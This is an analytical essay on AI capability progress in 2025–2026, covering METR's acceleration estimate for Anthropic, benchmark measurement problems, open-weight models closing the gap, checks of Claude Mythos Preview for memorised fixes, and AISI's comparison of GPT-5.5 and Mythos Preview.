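The doubling may be partly specific to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds METR's caution that Anthropic's earlier progress was comparatively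 slow. If so, some of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which does not speed up the frontier.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic credited the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research without significant help from AI. Anthropic employees disagree about AI's current share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

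In informal Slack polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is compatible with the company's overall progress only doubling in speed. Because the growth of training compute has not changed, Cotra assumes that better algorithms must supply the whole speed-up, which means they must arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace. The match with the poll is weak support, since the employees voted with emoji and Cotra's model is deliberately simple.

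Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says METR's reasons for crediting AI are also missing.

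METR reports that Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the confidential details could help rival developers speed up. This is plausible, and it implies that Anthropic expects competitors to gain from learning its methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As a result, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it.

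In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording doesn't show how close to two the figure might be. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that it was plausible the overall figure exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

### Lewis's objection: no scale with equal steps

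Claims such as "twice as fast" assume that each point on the scale stands for the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. A higher score shows that a model is better but not by how much, so the size of a jump has no definite value.

Lewis illustrates this with METR's time horizon, which rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 on the figures he uses. If each minute were an equal step of capability, this one update would exceed all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that. Taking the logarithm of the minutes avoids this conclusion, but the size of the jump then depends on the choice of the logarithm. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from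 GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it was possibly twice as large, while many users thought it was smaller.

The ECI has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Its logistic curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, but the data don't require this. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cut-off ends, which fitted equally well. Lewis considers the problem minor because the broad results stay the same.

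He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores can only rank the models, not establish how far apart they are. From 2024, designers added many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and by Lewis's calculation the newer benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones. As an index includes more of these tests, it gives more weight to the strengths of reasoning models, which can make their general progress look faster than it was.

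METR's original tasks have a similar seam between very short software actions and longer projects, and Lewis finds that progress appears to speed up as models cross it. The time horizon and the ECI could therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also treats both as applications of item response theory, although only the time horizon has a unit with a meaning outside the model. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark without a seam, showed no acceleration. Lewis's account would predict this, but so would Epoch AI's explanation about training, and Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive.

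### Order, dates and magnitudes

Stretching a scale can change the size of the gap between two models' scores, but not which model scores higher. The objection therefore applies to the score gap but not to calendar lag, which depends only on the order of the scores and the date the frontier first reached the follower's level. Calendar lag can still change with the choice of benchmarks, and an order based on a half-point difference means little on any scale.

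A jump measured in months ahead of trend is more reliable than one measured in points. If an analyst stretches the scale and the trend line together, the line still reaches the new model's score on the same date. The number of months does depend on which curve the analyst extends into the future. Epoch AI's scoring of the curves on later data is a fair test of that choice, and several curves did about equally well, so an estimate in months needs a range.

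Ratios between slopes are more sensitive to modeling assumptions. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks, the estimated ratio for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. All of them show faster progress, so that finding is fairly secure on this index, but the claim that progress was twice as fast depends on assumptions that the data cannot settle.

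Lewis would rather measure consequences directly, such as revenue or security incidents. He notes that coding agents changed how programmers work while the time horizon stayed on trend through Opus 4.5. Models may have been good enough before products and habits adapted to them, in which case a jump in use would come later than any jump in capability.

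## Claude Opus 4.5 and the developers that followed it, November 2025 to June 2026

Programmers often say that coding agents became dependable with Claude Opus 4.5, although the model was close to METR's trend and did not lead Epoch AI's index. Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025, within a week of Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) counts five changes of the "best" model around that month.

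### A three-point lead at launch

Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use". According to Anthropic's system card, it solved an average of 80.9% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified over five trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9%, or 15 fewer problems. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 76.2%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, whether Opus 4.5 led depended on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it could use for reasoning. It scored 59.3% with a limit of 128,000 tokens and 57.8% with 64,000, the limit used for most of the other results. OpenAI had reported a score between the two, 58.1%, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using its own harness and machines. Anthropic could not repeat that test because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not yet publicly available.

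Some other gains over Sonnet 4.5 were larger. On MCP Atlas, a test of working with many outside tools, the score rose from 43.8% to 62.3%. Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench Verified score with 76% fewer output tokens. It also scored higher than any human applicant on Anthropic's two-hour exam for performance engineers, though the company noted that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or instincts developed over years. Anthropic's testers said that tasks "near-impossible" for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach, but the company did not publish a list of them.

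Outside tests put Opus 4.5 near the top without a clear lead. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 70 on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with GPT-5.1 and three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. It came first on the firm's hard command-line test, with 44%. Overall, the launch figures show that Opus 4.5 had a narrow lead in coding and achieved it with less text.

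### Dependable by January

On release day, even an experienced user found it hard to see the difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) recounts spending the weekend with a preview of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The model did most of the work on a new version of his database tool, across 39 files. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, some of the work was unfinished, so he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

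Six weeks later, on 4 January, Willison had changed his mind. He described the winter's models as an inflection point, where small improvements tip "across an invisible capability line" and much harder coding problems become solvable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in February, said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and so has an interest in its success, wrote in a post Willison quoted in December that he had merged 259 pull requests in 30 days. He said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line.

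A year after the release, Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dated the first inflection point to November 2025. Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code whose default result was generally right. Before that, he had to correct the agent so often that he was not sure it saved him time. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which could pursue a goal by brute force if it had the right tools. The third came in September and October, when several models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that were fun to play. He had not yet decided whether Fable 5.2 marked a fourth.

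Willison credits OpenAI's GPT-5.1 family, also from November, with a similar effect on Codex. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI reached this level of dependability in the same month, so Opus 4.5 had no lead in it for others to close. Most of the public excitement was nevertheless about Claude Code. *Claude Codes*, a survey of reactions, observed that people were almost entirely praising that product and skipping over Codex and Google's Jules.

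A small gain in an agent's reliability can abruptly change whether programmers use it. In an invented example, a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 20 minutes of explaining and checking, plus another 100 minutes to untangle and redo the work if the agent fails. At a failure rate of 45%, the agent takes an average of 65 minutes of the programmer's time per job, so working by hand is faster. At 35%, the average is 55 minutes and the agent is worth using. The average falls steadily as the agent improves, but the programmer has no reason to switch until it drops below 60 minutes.

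This could explain why there were reports of a transformation despite a modest benchmark lead. It also makes the reports poor evidence of how large the improvement was, because programmers whose agent was already close to the break-even point would switch after a very small gain.

### Separating the model from Claude Code

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in *Claude Code Hits Different*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that the jump seemed to arrive at least weeks after Anthropic had put Opus 4.5 into Claude Code. He suspected that a small change to the product had produced large gains, real or perceived.

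Several things changed at about the same time as the model. On launch day, Anthropic gave Claude Code a better planning mode, which asks questions first, then writes a plan that the user can edit. It also released a desktop version that runs several sessions in parallel, cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds and removed their special usage caps. Over the holidays it doubled usage limits, according to Changelog's podcast *Opus 4.5 changed everything* (2026). Many programmers were also off work and free to experiment. Willison, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), dates the realisation of how much the agents could do to that December break. The excitement could therefore have come some weeks after the release without a hidden change to the product.

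Benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison, since a tester can put two models into the same harness. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* reproduces a set of results from February 2026 for three harnesses that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI built:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 76.0% | 78.2% | 2.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.4% | 77.8% | 9.4 |
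| OpenHands | 74.6% | 79.0% | 4.4 |

Opus 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 in all three harnesses, so the model itself had improved. Its scores also varied less between harnesses, by at most 1.2 points, compared with 7.6 for Sonnet 4.5. A programmer with a plain or badly adjusted harness would therefore have noticed a much larger improvement than one with a good harness. This may be why Willison, who was using Claude Code, noticed no improvement at first.

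The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a similar pattern on a harder test. In a plain harness that offers only a command line, Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% that Anthropic reported. OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex than in the plain harness, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. These results are some evidence against the view of Cloutier and colleagues that Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, explains why users preferred Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2. If Opus 4.5 had depended on Claude Code for its ability, it should have scored lower without it. METR's comparison of harnesses also found no significant effect.

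However, a benchmark records only whether the final code passes, not how easily a person can follow what the agent is doing, change its plan or stop it before it breaks something. A harness affects all of these. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". A trial could separate the effects of the model and the harness by randomly assigning programmers to the old or new model and to the old or new version of Claude Code. Usage figures such as Cherny's pull requests cannot, because the model and Claude Code changed together. The benchmark evidence supports a real but moderate improvement in the model, and the rest of the perceived jump probably came from the product, the lower price and the holidays.

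### Seventeen days to GPT-5.2, under three months to MiniMax M2.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 17 days after Opus 4.5. OpenAI reported 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, just below Anthropic's figure, and 55.6% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where Anthropic had reported 52.0% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 also led by 62 to 60 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for coding agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reported that it scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That was nearly five points above Opus 4.5. On published scores, Anthropic's lead over its main closed rival lasted between two and four weeks. OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.2 before Opus 4.5 came out, so this was more parallel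 development than copying.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. JLW Newsletter's *The Four-Point Gap* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 0.1 points below Opus 4.5. Progress was faster on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.3-Codex reached 77.3%, 18 points above Opus 4.5's score ten weeks earlier.

Open-weight models arrived in the same weeks. The Chinese company MiniMax released M2.5 in the second week of February and reported 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 77.8% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%. MiniMax described M2.5 as "on par with Opus 4.5" on its own test of building whole applications. It also reported that M2.5 beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified in two outside harnesses, by 0.8 points in Droid and 0.2 in OpenCode.

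Developers' own figures are open to doubt, but the SWE-bench team later tested the current models itself, using one simple harness and the same instructions for all. The table shows the team's results, published in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), beside the developers' figures. The figure for Kimi K2.6 comes from Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*.

| Model | Weights | Days after Opus 4.5 | Developer's figure | SWE-bench team's run |
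|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 0 | 80.9% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 17 | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 73 | 80.8% | 75.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | by mid-February | 76.8% | about 71% |
| GLM-5 | open | by mid-February | 77.8% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | open | about 80 | 80.2% | 75.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | about 146 | 80.2% | not in this run |

Every model scored lower in the common harness, but M2.5 fell by about as much as Opus 4.5 and stayed within a point of it, so neither selective reporting nor a specially adjusted harness can explain the near-tie. On the OpenHands Index, a broader set of coding tasks, mlabonne (2026) reports that M2.5 came fourth, behind Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

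Kimi K2.6 followed in about April. Zhipu, by then using the name Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model's context window holds a million tokens, five times as many as GLM-5.1's.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier and colleagues compare this episode with two earlier ones. They argue that each era starts when a closed developer jumps ahead, and that others then identify the main advances, reproduce them and close the gap. They measure how long an open-weight model took to match the first closed model of each era.

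For early scaling (2022 to 2024), they used tests of school mathematics, single-function programming, trivia and multiple-choice knowledge. Tests for the reasoning era included AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. For the agentic era, they used Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE, which cover software engineering, online research and office work. They ran most of the tests themselves and served the open models with the software and hardware in use at the time of release, so that later improvements in serving did not raise the models' scores.

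Each model's composite score is the plain average of its test results, scaled so that the era's best result on each test is 100. In the first era, OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with a score of 86, nearly 17 months after OpenAI began offering it to developers in March 2023.

The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's first R1 came within 12.1 points of it, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, with a composite score of 56.3. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, the stronger model on these tests, after six months, with a score of 72.4. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the closing time halves with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent".

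Because each test is scaled to its best result, a new leader can change the order of older models. For example, model A scores 40 and 60 on two tests and model B scores 50 and 45. If these are the best results so far, A's composite is 90 and B's is 87.5. A later model then scores 90 on the second test, which lowers the scaled scores of A and B on that test. A's composite falls to 73.3 and B's to 75, so B now leads even though neither model's test results have changed. The date on which one model passed another can therefore depend on later releases, at least when the two are close.

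### Two ratios and a choice of starting model

Three closing times give only two ratios, and both depend on which closed model is used as the starting point. Half of 8.5 months would be 4.25. The next closing time is close to that, at 4.8 months, if measured from Opus 4.5, but it is six months if measured from GPT-5.2, a fall of less than a third. Cloutier and colleagues choose Opus 4.5 because, in their view, most experts consider it the start of the agentic era. That choice rests on users' experience, but they use a benchmark composite to determine when other models have caught up, and GPT-5.2 did better on it than Opus 4.5.

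The first era's closing time is even more sensitive to the choice of starting model. The era's last leading model, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek V3 as its match about seven months later, in December, with 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as the starting models, the three closing times are roughly 7, 8.5 and 6 months, and the halving disappears. Their rule excludes GPT-4o because it was not the first model of its era. But it is hard to apply the rule as strictly to the agentic era, because Claude Code had been on general release for six months before Opus 4.5 appeared.

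The initial gap was also smaller for R1 (12.1 points) than for Llama 2 (35.8 points), each measured on its own era's scale. A follower that improves at a constant rate closes a smaller gap sooner, so a shorter closing time does not by itself show that followers have become faster. Release dates also add noise, because an open developer can only be seen to catch up on the day it publishes a model. If the rule held, the next closing time would be about 2.4 months, roughly the time between the releases of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2.

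Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw no such trend in February. He judged that the gap was holding steady at about six months and that the most likely future lag was six to nine months. The data fit his view at least as well. They support the narrower claim that open developers took less time to match Opus 4.5 than to match o1-preview. Establishing a law of halving would require data from more eras, with the starting models chosen in advance.

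### Near-equal scores in February, a usable open agent in June

Lambert had expected an "explosion in usage" once an open-weight model became as useful as Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, he judged that GLM-5.2 had reached that level and was the first open model that "feels right in coding harnesses as a general agent". By his standard, the lag behind Opus 4.5 was 204 days, or about 6.7 months, measured to the release of GLM-5.2's weights. On SWE-bench Verified, however, M2.5 had come within 0.7 points of Opus 4.5 after about 80 days.

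Part of the explanation is that SWE-bench Verified tests only single issues from Python projects, which are a small part of what programmers ask of an agent. By Willison's count, 231 of its 500 problems, or 46%, come from Django, a framework for building websites, not the almost three quarters that Lambert complains of. By February its scores also failed to reflect differences that were clear on other tests. Opus 4.6 scored no higher than Opus 4.5, even though METR's estimate of its time horizon was more than twice as long.

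The scores had not reached a ceiling, and open developers kept up as models improved. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard its operators have since archived, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%. Lambert had expected open models to stay close in coding because public code on GitHub and automatic tests supply plenty of training material. That material resembles the benchmark, so training on it can raise the score faster than it improves the model's work on unfamiliar projects.

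On the SemiAnalysis composite, which uses newer and longer tasks, the first open model to pass Opus 4.5 was Kimi K2.6, in April rather than February. Two months later, GLM-5.2 scored 16 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on the composite, whereas Kimi K2.6 had only tied with M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The more a test resembles long and varied work, the closer its crossing date is to Lambert's.

People do not always choose the model with the higher score, even on a broad composite. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, outscored Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute part of this preference to Anthropic's products. They also note that developers can raise scores on public benchmarks by training models on close imitations of the tasks.

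Lambert's 204-day figure is a personal judgement he made within about a week of the weights' release. He tried GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, which kept the harness constant, and the model felt right to him immediately, although sending an image to the text-only model made the session unusable until he cleared it. He also relied on praise from other researchers and on Arena's agent leaderboard, where GLM-5.2 at maximum effort matched Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning switched off. He had not tried GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.7, the open models that came just before. One of them may already have been good enough, which would make the practical lag shorter than 204 days.

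## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, April 2026

While open-weight developers were still closing in on Opus 4.5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that it did not put on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, describes "a striking leap" in many test scores over Opus 4.6, then two months old. The benchmark gains were large, whereas programmers had noticed an improvement in Opus 4.5 that benchmarks barely showed. Few people outside Anthropic could try Mythos Preview, so the argument about the size of the improvement rests almost entirely on test results.

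### Twenty-four points on SWE-bench Pro

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | not given | 80.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | not given | not given |

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at its highest effort setting and averaged five trials of each test. It took competitors' scores from their own reports or public leaderboards. The SWE-bench Pro scores cover 731 public problems from actively maintained projects. These problems require larger fixes, usually across several files. Mythos Preview solved about 178 more problems than Opus 4.6 and about 147 more than GPT-5.4.

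The lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave its model five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, with a budget of a million tokens per task, in a standard harness called Terminus-2. OpenAI had used a specialised harness for GPT-5.4, so the seven-point difference is inexact. The test also has fixed time limits, which lower a slow model's score even when it is on course for a correct answer. Anthropic therefore ran a corrected version of the tasks with a four-hour limit, roughly four times the usual one. Mythos Preview rose to 92.1%, while GPT-5.4 reached 75.3% in OpenAI's Codex, a gap of 17 points. Under the normal limits, Anthropic had measured only 68.3% for GPT-5.4, well below OpenAI's own figure, and by that measurement Mythos Preview led by 14 points instead of 7.

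An outside partner tested an early version on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also reported that the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, and that the problem was unusually easy to check.

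The jump looks more ordinary on another coding test, in which the AI has to make a small language model train as fast as possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a repeat of the test on identical hardware, after the company found that earlier runs had used a mixture of processors. The average speed-up was 16 times for Opus 4.5, 31 times for Opus 4.6 and 61 times for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview about doubled the result of Opus 4.6, which had itself nearly doubled that of Opus 4.5 in February. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, reached 51 times.

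METR could not settle the question with its time horizon measure because its estimate of at least 16 hours had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure.

### Checking the patches for memorised fixes

SWE-bench problems come from public projects, so part of the gain could come from answers the model saw in training. Anthropic removes known test material from its training data but still saw signs of memorised answers in the Verified, Multilingual and Pro versions of the test. In one case the model wrote and tested its own fix, then seemed to recall the human fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

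To estimate how much this mattered, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the project's real fix and assign a probability that the patch came from memory. Evidence included code copied word for word where other solutions were possible, and matching distinctive comments. The model was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program separately flagged long matching comments.

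Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older Claude comparison models. If either check flagged any attempt at a problem, Anthropic dropped that problem for all the models and recalculated their scores. It repeated this across the full range of cut-offs for the auditor's probability. At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each test and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview had also improved on private tests that were not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, although the results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder problems.

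This kind of check can miss many memorised solutions. Suppose an older model solves 50 of 100 problems, and a newer one solves the same 50 plus 20 more from memory. If the auditor flags 12 of those 20 and the tester drops them, the older model has solved 57% of the remaining 88 problems and the newer one 66%. The newer model still leads by nine points, entirely because of the eight memorised solutions the auditor missed. Trying other cut-offs helps only if the auditor tends to give memorised patches higher probabilities than patches that weren't memorised.

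*How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis of public data, makes this objection, citing a program by K. Matthew Dupree, and adds two based on the scores. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them (59.4%) flawed. Many had overly specific tests, such as ones that required the exact name of a new function. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved at least 51 of the 82. A model can sometimes guess a required name, so 83.6% is not a strict limit, and by September models from several developers had passed it. Mythos Preview's score is still poor evidence of a jump in ability.

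The other objection concerns SWE-bench Pro, whose designers chose projects with licences that make the code less likely to be in training data. According to a reading of Anthropic's chart, the auditor's median memorisation probability was 42% on Pro and 35% on Verified. Either the training data held more Pro solutions than expected or the auditor's probabilities are unreliable. The chart also implies that Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on SWE-bench Pro, not the 77.8% in Anthropic's table.

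Memorisation could explain the whole 24-point lead only if the auditor missed most of the copied fixes. Some of the lead is therefore probably a real gain, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much. *How good is Mythos?* suggests a simpler test, in which the model is asked for the solution given the problem description but not the codebase.

### Five months above Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with the company's past rate of progress on AECI, its in-house version of Epoch AI's index. The calculation draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The trend line includes only Anthropic models that set a new company record. Up to Opus 4.6 there were eight, and the line through them rises by 13.6 points a year. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above it.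 Dividing each surplus by the yearly rise converts it into time:

Mythos Preview: 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months

Opus 4.7: 1.0 ÷ 13.6 = 0.07 years, or just under 1 month

The five-month surplus alone was not enough to tell whether the pace had changed permanently. The estimate is also rough, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic acknowledged it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

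The result for Opus 4.7 is within the normal scatter around the trend line. If all of Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, Opus 4.7 should have been clearly above it. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above trend because it could make use of its larger size. On that view, Anthropic moved up once to a bigger kind of model while its usual models kept improving at the same rate. The Opus 4.7 result doesn't rule out a later acceleration. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, so it had little time to speed up work on Opus 4.7.

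Claude Mythos 5 was a better test because it came out later and set a new record. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, a gain of 2.4 points in 63 days. The old trend of 13.6 points a year would have produced a gain of 2.3. Anthropic therefore interpreted Mythos Preview as a one-time upward shift in the trend, with no change in slope. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and likewise found the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement".

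The match between 2.4 and 2.3 is less exact than it looks because the 95% interval for Mythos 5 is eight points wide. The data do not exclude a gain of 4.7 points, which a doubled pace would have predicted. The public models of spring 2026 were therefore only weak evidence for a single jump, and METR's later assessment, which included unreleased models, suggested otherwise.

AI's small contribution to the jump gave Anthropic another reason to doubt a lasting acceleration. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company calculated that this would less than double overall progress. In the first weeks, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried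 out a plan that a person had specified.

### Eight months in two, or one to two months ahead

A more dramatic claim also circulated in the spring, that Anthropic had made over eight months of progress in two. It comes from fitting two lines to the same index, one before a break point and one after. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the index rises by 15.7 points a year before it and 67.4 after it, or 4.3 times as fast, so two months at the new pace equal 8.6 at the old one. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the ratio drops to 1.86. The choice of break point matters so much because hardly any models lie on the later line, and Mythos Preview largely determines its slope.

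The surplus of 5.8 points gives a somewhat lower figure. The old trend would have added 2.3 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, the total gain was about eight points, or seven months of progress at the old rate. The old trend would have produced two of those months of progress anyway, which leaves a lead of five months. "Eight months in two" and "five months ahead" are therefore closer than they sound, because the first counts all the progress and the second counts only the progress above the trend.

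*How good is Mythos?* arrives at a much smaller lead by placing the model on Epoch AI's public index, where the trend includes every developer. It tries three methods:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores on the benchmarks Epoch AI uses | 160.4 | about 1 month | −1 to 3.7 months |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified and a few tests added | 161.5 | 2 months | 0.3 to 4.5 months |
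| Conversion of Anthropic's AECI score | 161 | 1.6 months | −1 to 4 months |

Most of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. The third row keeps Anthropic's private benchmarks and still gives less than two months, so the choice of tests cannot be the main reason. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a public score of 156 for Anthropic's model of 5 February and 160 for an OpenAI model of 5 March. Mythos Preview scored about 161, which was five points above Anthropic's previous best but only one point above OpenAI's. Much of the apparent jump therefore took Anthropic from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead of it. The index shifts a little whenever Epoch AI adds data, so a one-point lead is uncertain.

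Mowshowitz thinks it is right to compare Claude models with each other. That is the right comparison for judging whether Anthropic's own research has sped up, but it is misleading as a measure of how far the frontier moved.

The lead also varied between skills. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, its largest lead on any test the analysis treats as reliable. The figure for SWE-bench Verified is ten months, mainly because scores there had been flat for nearly a year. On Humanity's Last Exam without web search the lead was 1.2 months, and on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the model was on trend. Without SWE-bench Pro, the higher of the two estimates from public scores would fall by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress. Mythos Preview therefore stood out most in coding, which is also where the doubts about memorisation apply.

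### GPT-5.5 draws level within the month

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. It scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly above Mythos Preview's 82.0%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the closest independent comparison, testing how well both models could carry out simulated cyberattacks. The results are relevant to agentic coding because the attacks require many of the same skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards the models' cyberattack abilities as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

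| Model | Expert-level tasks | Full network simulations completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | none |

The expert tasks are the hardest of four levels in a set of 95 separate problems, and the difference between the top two models is within the margin of error. The simulation is a single 32-step exercise on an imitation company network. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ten attempts are weak evidence of which model is better, because two models that each had a 25% chance of success would still differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so neither result shows what the models could do against a well-protected company.

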